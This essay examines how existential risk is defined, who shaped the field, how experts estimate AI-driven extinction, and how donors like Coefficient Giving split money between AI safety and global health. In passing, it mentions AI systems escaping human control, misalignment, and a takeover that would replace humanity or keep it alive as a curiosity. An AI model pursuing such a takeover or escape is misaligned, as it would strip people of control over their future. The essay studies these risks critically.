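# Who decides what counts as an existential threat, and whose present-day harms are left out

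## What is an existential risk, and which harms fall outside it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), and a small academic field, existential risk studies, has since grown around it. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique by two of its own researchers, the field's ideas have reached reports by the UN Secretary-General, and its institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors.

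Critics of the term "existential risk" hold that a small, wealthy and mostly Western group decided what it covers, and that it pushes aside people who are already suffering harm. Defenders answer that extinction would fall on everyone, including the poor, and that people can care about preventing it without neglecting other problems. Both positions are hard to judge without the exact wording, because several definitions are in use and they differ on some of the disputed cases.

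### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom classifies risks by scope and intensity. A harm is personal, local or global in scope, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors. It is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Other combinations fall outside the category. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

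Bostrom does not count a world war fought with conventional weapons as an existential risk, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that calling such events "endurable" does not make them acceptable, and that they could well be terminal for persecuted groups. But in the same paper he describes the world wars, smallpox and AIDS, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them much changed the sum of human happiness or the long-term fate of the species. Beard and Torres (2024) took the title of their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, from this phrase.

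Extinction is only one way to meet the definition. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four types:

- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or malice.
- **Crunch:** human life goes on, but humankind never develops into "posthumanity", a successor stage with capacities far beyond present human ones. Bostrom's candidate causes include exhausted resources, a stagnant world government and plain technological difficulty.
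- **Shriek:** posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because a small group controls the first superintelligent machine and imposes its own values.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom reworded the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and ...". He also changed the standard from posthumanity to technological maturity, which Cremer and Kemp report as a level of technology that permits the highest feasible "economic productivity and control over nature". The four types of existential risk became extinction before maturity, failure to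 reach maturity because civilisation collapses or levels off, maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, and ruin after maturity. By this measure, a civilisation that permanently stops developing has suffered a catastrophe even if nobody in it is unhappy.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) points out that the new adjective "premature" is necessary because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only through the heat death of the universe. The other new adjective, "desirable", is harder to apply because it requires a view of what a good future contains. Bostrom noted this problem in 2002 but did not try to resolve it. In his example, "desirable" gives special weight to people now alive, most of whom would rather not die. Even a smooth passage to a posthuman world eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today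 would miss it.

### Potential and expected value

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. The catastrophe could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. Ord deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines humanity's "potential", which makes the definition easier for people with different values to accept but harder to apply.

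Part of the difficulty is that humanity's potential can shrink without vanishing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, an eventual escape would show that the loss was never permanent, but if it doesn't count, the term leaves out exactly the sort of event that people invented it to help prevent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives.

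Some invented numbers show the difference. A free future scores 100 and a future under the regime scores 0. Freedom was certain before the takeover, and the chance of escape is now 1%. If "potential" means the best future still possible, it is 100 both before and after the takeover, so no catastrophe has occurred. But expected value has dropped from 100 to 1.

Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

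E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

where α is whatever share of the loss from extinction one regards as "large". Greaves suggests that 90% would do, and that 50% would also be reasonable. Extinction thus becomes the unit of measurement, which only works if extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves accepts that this is controversial. Some approaches to population ethics give no clear verdict on it, and people who hold them would need a different benchmark.

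The inequality also doesn't require a harm to be permanent, so a harm that ends within a few decades could in principle qualify by size alone. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates more tormented people this century than the expected number of people who will live after 2200. Greaves suggests that one may want to add a permanence condition to exclude such unrealistic cases and focus on the ones that cause real concern. The harms people suffer today are far too small to qualify, with or without that condition.

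### Neighbouring terms

Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all human beings die. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend this term wherever it fits, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review, finds no single precise definition of the term, which generally means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Many writers set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of humanity, with recovery still possible.

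Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the overriding priority in many decisions. The argument usually relies on expected value. Cremer and Kemp cite one low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. On that figure, an action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Concern about existential risk does not depend on longtermism, because a person who gives no weight to future generations still has reason to fear an event that would kill everybody.

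In artificial intelligence, the same division has produced two fields. AI safety covers research and policy on misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. AI ethics deals with harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) place the concerns of both fields on one scale of severity. Individual and local harms, such as biased hiring software, are at the lower end, and a public database records more than a thousand such incidents. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more. Existential risks would prevent humanity from ever recovering its full potential. The two fields are not sharply separated, and Grey and Segerie argue that harms visible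 now could grow into catastrophic ones.

### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, an equitable society that lasts a billion years without advanced technology, the loss of an island nation's land, and an algorithm that wrongly denies medical care to a million people.

| Case | Extinction risk | Global catastrophic risk | Existential, 2002 and 2013 wordings | Existential, as loss of long-term potential | Existential, as loss of expected value |
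|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | No | Yes | No, if humanity recovers | No, if humanity recovers | No, unless recovery becomes unlikely |
| Billion-year society | No | No | Yes, if the halt is permanent | Depends on the meaning of "potential" | Depends on the theory of value, and on whether an event caused it |
| Island nation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Algorithm | No | No | No | No | No |

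The pandemic would kill some 800 million people, many more than any war or plague on record, but it is still a global endurable harm in Bostrom's grid. It would count as existential under all the broader definitions if the survivors fell back to subsistence and never rebuilt an advanced civilisation. Under the expected-value definition, its classification depends on how likely permanent collapse is. A pandemic that left a 5% chance of permanent collapse would remove about a twentieth of the future's expected value, well short of half, while one that left a 95% chance would meet even the stricter threshold.

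Cremer and Kemp offer the billion-year society as an objection to Bostrom's approach. They are right that it qualifies as an existential catastrophe under his definitions, at least if the halt in technology is permanent. A society that could resume development whenever it liked would not yet have lost any potential. The permanent case is a crunch in the 2002 scheme and a failure to reach maturity in the 2013 scheme. Cremer and Kemp also say that the approach morally equates this future with near-term extinction by nuclear war, but that does not follow from the wording. "Drastic" sets a threshold, and one loss above it can be far worse than another.

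How large the loss is depends on what one values. A population of ten billion, each living a hundred years, adds up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. Cremer and Kemp also cite an estimate of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives for a civilisation that spreads between the stars. Someone who adds up well-being across all lives will conclude that the stable society has lost nearly all the value the future could have held, even if the larger future was always unlikely, while someone who cares mainly that people live justly and well may see no loss. The expected-value definition raises another difficulty because it applies to events. Greaves observes that one might regard the settlement of space as an event of enormous positive value without regarding the failure ever to settle it as a catastrophe, because that failure does not happen on any particular day.

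The loss of the island nation never counts as an existential risk, but only because its scope is local. The land is lost permanently, and for the people who lived there the loss may be as drastic as any can be. If they resettle and keep a common life, the harm is classed as local and endurable, and if they cease to exist as a people, it is classed as local and terminal, the same category as genocide. Extreme climate change could itself be existential if it permanently and massively reduced the number of people the Earth can support, but the loss of the island would then be one effect of that catastrophe and would add almost nothing to its measured size.

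The algorithm is even further from qualifying as an existential risk. A million people are about one eight-thousandth of humanity, so the harm would have to be about 800 times larger to reach even the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. For each patient who dies, it is, in Bostrom's terms, a personal terminal harm. No existing definition would include this case or the island, but whether the billion-year society counts depends almost entirely on which definition is used.

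### Three separate complaints

Critics of the concept of existential risk often raise several objections together. In the summary of their paper, Cremer and Kemp object to inadequate definitions, an unrepresentative moral outlook and dangerous policy advice in a single sentence. Each of these objections needs a different kind of support.

A critic may object to the definition's content, either as too wide, because it includes a peaceful society that stops inventing things, or as too narrow, because it excludes the destruction of a people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the second kind of objection. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, it argues that people whom a regime permanently strips of political life have lost their existential condition, whatever happens to the species. Only moral and conceptual argument can settle such a dispute, regardless of who wrote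 the definition.

Another complaint is that the wrong people made the definition. Cremer and Kemp concede that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They worry that a narrow group is settling a question that concerns everyone, and that worry would remain even if the group happened to settle it well. Assessing the complaint requires knowing who took part and who paid, and having some view of who is entitled to a say.

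Another complaint is that using the definition has bad effects, because it draws money, legislation and attention away from people suffering harm now, or gives governments an excuse for extreme measures. Whether this has happened is largely an empirical question, to be checked against budgets, statutes and surveys. A patient whom the algorithm turned away could accept "existential risk" as a sensible name for threats to the whole species, and have no objection to the philosophers who coined it, but still have a grievance if the health regulator lost its budget to a programme on extinction.

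## Who set the definition, and who pays for the work done under it?

Scientists warned in public about human extinction for half a century before anyone defined existential risk. Beard and Torres begin with the Manhattan Project scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. They then cover Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons, and Carl Sagan's 1980s campaign about nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. Most of these people were worried about one hazard because it would kill people.

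In his 2002 paper, Bostrom grouped all the hazards under one heading and measured the loss by the future that humanity would miss. The paper's vocabulary came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Bostrom was a leading transhumanist and had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The paper came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which grew out of that association. Its readers would hardly have been surprised by a definition that treats the failure to reach "posthumanity" as a catastrophe.

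The definition spread through citation; no scientific academy or treaty conference drafted it. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021, against 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that focuses instead on what makes societies vulnerable to disaster. The comparison favors Bostrom, whose first paper came out sixteen years earlier. But Cremer and Kemp also note that the rival frameworks classify risks differently without offering another definition of existential risk, so even researchers who disliked Bostrom's approach kept using his term. Some later writers use it more loosely. Beard and Torres quote Adrian Currie, who uses it to mean a threat to the existence of something, which may be a species or a culture.

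### Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's philosophy department in 2005. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped set up an organisation in Atlanta in 2000 that moved to California in 2005 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It came to work on the danger that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who became rich through Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014. The University of California, Berkeley, opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

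Many people at these institutions came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Toby Ord co-founded one of its first organisations, Giving What We Can, after deciding to give a large share of his income to the charities that would do most for well-being. The movement's early causes were global poverty and tropical disease. Some members later turned to longtermism, reasoning that most people who will ever live have yet to be born. Beard and Torres estimate that by 2020 effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority".

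They also describe a newer group from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Many of its members have no interest in maximising future value, and some oppose the idea. The group studies how failures in food supply, climate and government could combine, and its members tend to write about "global catastrophic risk" or "civilisation collapse" rather than humanity's potential. Treating the field as a single school is therefore misleading, although the definition comes from one part of it.

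Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. The institute describes an administrative conflict and does not mention a dispute over definitions. By the time the institute closed, much of the work on AI had moved to independent non-profits, many around San Francisco, and no university has a say in what they study.

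### Who belongs to the field

Nobody has taken a census of existential risk researchers. The closest substitute is a regular, voluntary survey of effective altruists, which includes people who work on malaria or farm animals and leaves out researchers who want nothing to do with the movement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had 2,166 valid responses; 71% of respondents were men, 76% were white, and 82% were 34 or younger. In 2024, 69% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. About 1,850 people answered the 2024 questions on causes, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

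The geographical part of *EA Survey 2024* identifies London, the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington as hubs of effective altruism. The Bay Area's share has fallen since the early surveys while Washington's has grown, perhaps because more members now work on policy. The earlier transhumanist circle was even less diverse. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men.

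The membership is 75% white and lives mostly in rich English-speaking countries. Its racial makeup is fairly close to that of Britain, which is about four-fifths white, and the United States, which is about three-fifths white. It doesn't resemble that of humanity as a whole, on whose behalf people in the field speak. The imbalance between men and women is large by either comparison.

The main research centres grew up in a handful of the world's most selective universities, and Cremer and Kemp place most of the field in Oxford, Cambridge or the Bay Area. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce and that has the power to make decisions. The field clearly meets the first condition, but the second is more debatable because academics advise rather than legislate. Cremer and Kemp point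 out, however, that the field's scholars deliberately seek influence over policy and have obtained some.

### Whose probabilities count

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the chance of it from historical records. They rely on people's judgement instead, and have to decide whom to ask. Some estimates come from one person. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres consider his estimate to be of little scientific value, although it drew attention to the subject. Ord's well-known estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years is also a personal judgement. The largest part of that risk is from artificial intelligence, which he puts at one in ten.

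Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and about a fifth, 352 people, replied. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

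The method includes a wide range of researchers, many of them in China and many who have never read Bostrom, so it is hard to dismiss the answers as the opinion of one clique. But it selects people by their publication record in machine learning, which shows that they can build and test learning systems. That record doesn't show that they can forecast, or that they know how governments, armies and markets would react to the systems. People who study those questions professionally were not invited.

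Forecasting tournaments are one attempt to correct this by including people with a proven record of prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about politics and economics. Participants made individual forecasts, then debated in teams for months and revised their numbers. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, about 3% against 0.4%, and the debate did little to close it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so it is difficult to say how much the experts' higher forecasts reflect their expertise rather than their social circle.

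The superforecasters' record on AI has since suffered. Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that new models have reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or domain experts predicted, and that the domain experts came closer. This removes one reason for trusting the superforecasters' lower number, although a person can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about whether it ends in disaster.

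None of these exercises gathers the views of a garment worker in Dhaka or a farmer in Malawi. Asking them may add little to an estimate of how likely an AI system is to escape control. But a probability only becomes a reason to act once somebody decides how much risk is tolerable and what is worth giving up to reduce it, and publishing a machine learning paper gives a person no special authority on those questions. The same experts often end up answering them anyway, because they have already been consulted about the probability.

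### The 2023 statement

The most widely quoted sentence about extinction from AI came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit with funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). On 30 May 2023 it published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...".

More than 350 people signed at the start. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of the three leading AI companies at the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese institutions also signed, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the support was not only Western. The great majority of signatories were people who build AI, study it or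 invest in it.

The statement is weaker evidence of expert opinion than the surveys, because nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign. It mentions extinction but not potential, posthumanity or future generations, so a person could sign it out of concern only for people now alive. It also gives no probability and proposes no policy. Its brevity allowed company executives and their critics to sign the same text, and left open what any of them would have to do, or stop doing, as a result.

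### Who pays

The field has depended on a few very rich donors from the start. Cremer and Kemp assembled a partial list in December 2021. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, backed a $25 million AI safety programme there. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, finance Open Philanthropy, which had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million. Open Philanthropy's grants by then came to $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Some of the donors also sat on the advisory boards of the institutions they funded, though this doesn't establish whether their interests shape the conclusions.

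Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and began taking more money from other donors. The sums are now far larger than those on the 2021 list. According to its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on preventing misalignment.

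| Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: AI safety, security, field-building | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient: biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September | Coefficient Giving |

Totals for AI safety funding depend on what is included. Berger's letter gives $157 million for technical research alone in 2025, while Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a grantmaking platform, gets $409 million for Coefficient by adding two of its funds. Manifund's estimates for all the funders it lists in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting, and Coefficient accounts for more than half. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, comes next with an expected $250 million, although by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Longview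 Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, might direct $200 million, and Schmidt Sciences is expected to give $20 million.

Fewer people decide than the number of separate funders suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began as a vehicle for Tallinn's giving. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million in 2025 grants as AI funding. In its main 2026 round the fund recommended $63 million, of which Tallinn provides a little over half and Moskovitz the rest. Moskovitz also backs the largest funder on Manifund's list, to which the fund is one of the main alternatives. Some funders are trying to spread the work more widely. The Astralis Foundation, for example, draws on more than a dozen donors, refuses money from major AI companies, and funds AI safety groups in Europe and Asia, including one in Singapore.

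Other funders pay for work on AI's present-day harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a joint five-year, $500 million programme on how AI affects democracy, education, labour and culture. If they spend it evenly, that is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The comparison is rough, since these foundations also make grants outside the programme, and governments and universities fund research on discrimination and privacy, but the gap is wide among private donors who give specifically to AI causes.

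Some funding is hard to class as work on either existential threats or present-day harms. In June 2026, ASU's university notice *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised $10–30 million from Coefficient for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and well-being, with special attention to poorer countries. The call excluded projects to build new AI health tools, but a study of an algorithm that turns patients away from a clinic could fall within its subject.

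Overall, global health still receives more effective altruist funding than global catastrophic risk. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimates that organisations guided by the movement's principles moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health and 30% to catastrophic risk, up from 20% the year before. Coefficient, however, gave about 35% of its money to global health and 50% to catastrophic risk. Excluding Coefficient, catastrophic risk received a tenth of the money. The apparent importance of existential risk in the movement's budget therefore depends heavily on one funder.

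### How a cause gets to the top of the list

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by three criteria. Importance is the scale and severity of a problem, neglectedness is how little attention and money it receives, and tractability is how much progress additional resources would bring. Effective altruists often turn these into a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

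The last factor is neglectedness. A million dollars adds 10% to a field that spends $10 million a year and 0.1% to a field that spends $1 billion. If the other two factors are equal, the same donation does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

The definition of existential risk affects the first factor. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and lowers the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. The eight billion people alive now have perhaps forty years left on average, or 320 billion years in total. A millionth of that is 320,000 years, so the programme buys a year of life for about $310. Since July 2026, Coefficient's threshold for global health grants has been $100 per year of healthy life, so the programme fails if only present people are counted. Including the 10¹⁶ future people in the low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite, at seventy years each,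 reduces the cost to about a hundredth of a cent per year of life, far less than bed nets or vaccines can achieve.

All of these inputs are invented except the threshold and the population figures, but they show when the category matters. If the same $100 million lowered the risk by one in a hundred thousand, the programme would cost about $31 per year of life, counting only people alive today, and would meet the threshold. The appeal to humanity's potential decides the ranking when the reduction in risk is very small, and nobody can check whether a reduction that small is real.

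The neglectedness criterion favours unfamiliar dangers. Bostrom observed in 2013 that scholars had published far more papers about dung beetles than about human extinction. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists put AI ahead of nuclear war and climate change because so few people worked on it, and not necessarily because they thought it the likeliest cause of catastrophe. That reason weakens as a field attracts money. AI safety was a tiny field when Open Philanthropy entered it in 2015, but a billion dollars a year from one funder is making it less neglected. Governments have meanwhile cut health aid steeply, which makes global health more neglected. Other things being equal, a grantmaker who applied the criterion consistently would move some money back to global health. Coefficient's leaders don't think other things have stayed equal, because they now expect transformative AI sooner.

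The ranking also doesn't settle the largest decision, which is how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risk. Coefficient runs these as separate portfolios because it sees no agreed way to weigh a child's life against a change in the odds of extinction. Its staff try to equalise the value of the last dollar spent within each portfolio, but only sometimes between them. The organisation's leaders and donors decide the split by judging how much money each moral outlook deserves.

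### Would the money have gone to the poor?

Critics within and around the movement argue that money for existential risk goes mostly to well-paid researchers in wealthy Western countries, and that it would otherwise have gone to the global poor. Some add that the salaries are certain to be paid, while the benefit to humanity depends on contested beliefs, and that the people who hold those beliefs are often the ones receiving the salaries.

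Defenders reply that one should judge an organisation by the effects of its work, not its payroll. Covid-19 pushed millions of people in poorer countries into extreme poverty, so pandemic preparation serves them even if the laboratory is in Boston. Work on AI would serve them too if AI turns out to be as dangerous or transformative as its builders expect. This reply is sound, but the charge is about what else the money could have done. At Coefficient's threshold of $100 per year of healthy life, the $351 million it committed to AI safety in 2025 would buy about 3.5 million such years, if enough projects at that price were available. A defender has to believe that the AI work was worth at least as much.

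Whether the poor lost that sum depends on the donor. Tallinn has funded work on existential risk for well over a decade, and there is little reason to think he would otherwise have spent the money on bed nets. But Moskovitz and Tuna fund both causes through an organisation that exists to compare them. Berger concedes in his letter that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", so the charge has some force, at least for their money.

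Events in 2026 complicate the answer. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its planned giving for the year through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that specialises in global health, from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That commitment nearly doubles the total it had given on GiveWell's advice over the previous decade. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects the 2026 total to approach or pass $1 billion. In August, the two organisations jointly paid $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Coefficient Giving calls its largest grant ever. A $165 million fund followed in September to help poorer countries keep health services running as foreign aid falls.

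So global health funding at Coefficient also did well in the years when its AI safety funding grew fastest. This rules out the crudest form of the charge, that AI safety has taken over the global health budget. But global health might still have received more if Coefficient had no interest in AI.

The increase may not last, either. Coefficient describes it as a one-off surge of money it would otherwise have spent later. It is spending faster mainly because it expects other donors to arrive, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) warns that their gifts depend on the price of "some extremely volatile assets". Moore expects many of the new donors to come from the AI boom and mentions Amodei, who pledged a tenth of lifetime income to charity while still a student. A lesser reason for spending faster is the belief that AI, if handled safely, could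 make the world so much richer that the poor will need less aid in future, so aid is worth more now.

The two causes are also linked through Coefficient's investments. Since October 2026, when Coefficient invests in a for-profit company working on AI or biosecurity, it has by default given its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. According to Manifund, this is meant to keep Coefficient from having a financial stake in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though shares in young companies may end up worth far less.

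All of this giving is small beside public aid. Governments spend well over $100 billion a year on development assistance, while Moore's figures imply roughly $600 million for catastrophic risk in 2025, less than 1% of that. Patients in countries that have lost their foreign health funding have suffered much more from decisions in Washington and other capitals than from any grant to an AI laboratory. The philanthropic money still matters more than its size suggests, because donors can direct it to the cheapest ways of saving lives, and each dollar spent elsewhere could have gone to those instead.

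## Does the definition rest on the values of a small group?

Donors determine how much work researchers can do on existential risk, but the goal of that work comes from the definition, and Cremer and Kemp think the definition depends on unusual values. Their argument comes down to four claims:

1. Nobody can apply the standard definitions of existential risk without a view of what makes the future valuable.
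2. In practice the field's view combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.
3. Few people hold that combination.
4. A field that speaks for all of humanity should not rest on values that few people hold.

Total utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. A happy life counts the same whether the person is alive today or would otherwise never exist. Combined with transhumanism and strong longtermism, this theory implies that a technologically mature civilisation could hold an enormous amount of value, that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. Cremer and Kemp call this set of beliefs the techno-utopian approach. They find it in the field's best-known books, including Ord's *The Precipice* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,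 though they acknowledge that not every author accepts every part.

Before Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, some early reviewers had told Cremer and Kemp that no such approach exists, or that it does not dominate if it does. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an "ideal type", a simplified model of what many texts have in common, much as "capitalism" covers very different economies. That is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the charge hard to refute, because an author who rejects one of the beliefs still looks like a partial example. It is safer to examine what someone must accept to use each definition.

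### Where the values come in

Bostrom stated his values openly. In his 2013 scheme, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, and he wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be one. Someone who sees no particular value in posthuman life has little reason to agree. Cremer and Kemp give Bostrom some credit for being open about his values, since readers can then reject them.

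His wording also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that an AI takeover could kill every human without ending the civilisation that humans began, because the machines would carry it on. Conversely, an AI that seized control and made the future nearly worthless would have caused an existential catastrophe even if it kept *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. Most people who hear the phrase "existential risk" probably think of neither case.

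Ord's definition and the expected-value definition don't specify what "potential" and "value" mean, so in principle anyone can supply their own meanings. Cremer and Kemp reply that the definitions' authors supply theirs anyway. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on the settlement of space, and Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp don't see why a person who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. One answer is that close to half of all children died before adulthood in societies without modern medicine, and people don't have to be transhumanists to find that terrible. But this is an objection to high child mortality, so it would not apply to a simple society that somehow kept its vaccines and clean water.

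The abstract wording also doesn't specify how much loss is enough. In a passage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, Ord leaves the thresholds vague but requires humanity to have lost most of its potential, with hardly any left. An analyst has to know what to measure to judge whether hardly any is left. Two analysts could agree on every forecast about a future world government and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because one values order and the other values dissent. Cremer and Kemp's claim that the definitions need a theory of value is therefore correct for every outcome the definitions cover other than extinction.

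### The Long Reflection

Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is and what to do with it, and only then commit itself to a particular future.

Cremer and Kemp object that the plan is circular. Reaching existential security means removing the threats to humanity's potential, and people can't identify those threats without knowing what that potential is. They are supposed to work that out during the Long Reflection, which starts only after they have reached existential security.

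Ord's defenders can reply that people often protect their options before they know what they want. A student who has no idea what career to choose can still be sure that dying at twenty would rule out any career. If humanity's potential is the whole range of futures open to it, it makes sense to keep that range wide, and an asteroid strike would narrow it on anybody's view. Cremer and Kemp concede this but add that the reply cannot cover every case, because existential risk researchers don't want to keep every option open. Permanent global tyranny is one possible future, and in trying to prevent it, the researchers have already decided which futures are worth keeping.

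The circularity is real but less serious than it looks, because humanity could begin with the dangers that nearly every outlook condemns and revise the list as discussion went on. A more serious problem arises when a step towards safety also settles some of the questions that people meant to discuss later. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists are about to acquire biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the chance of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. But the new government would permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and tighten its control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

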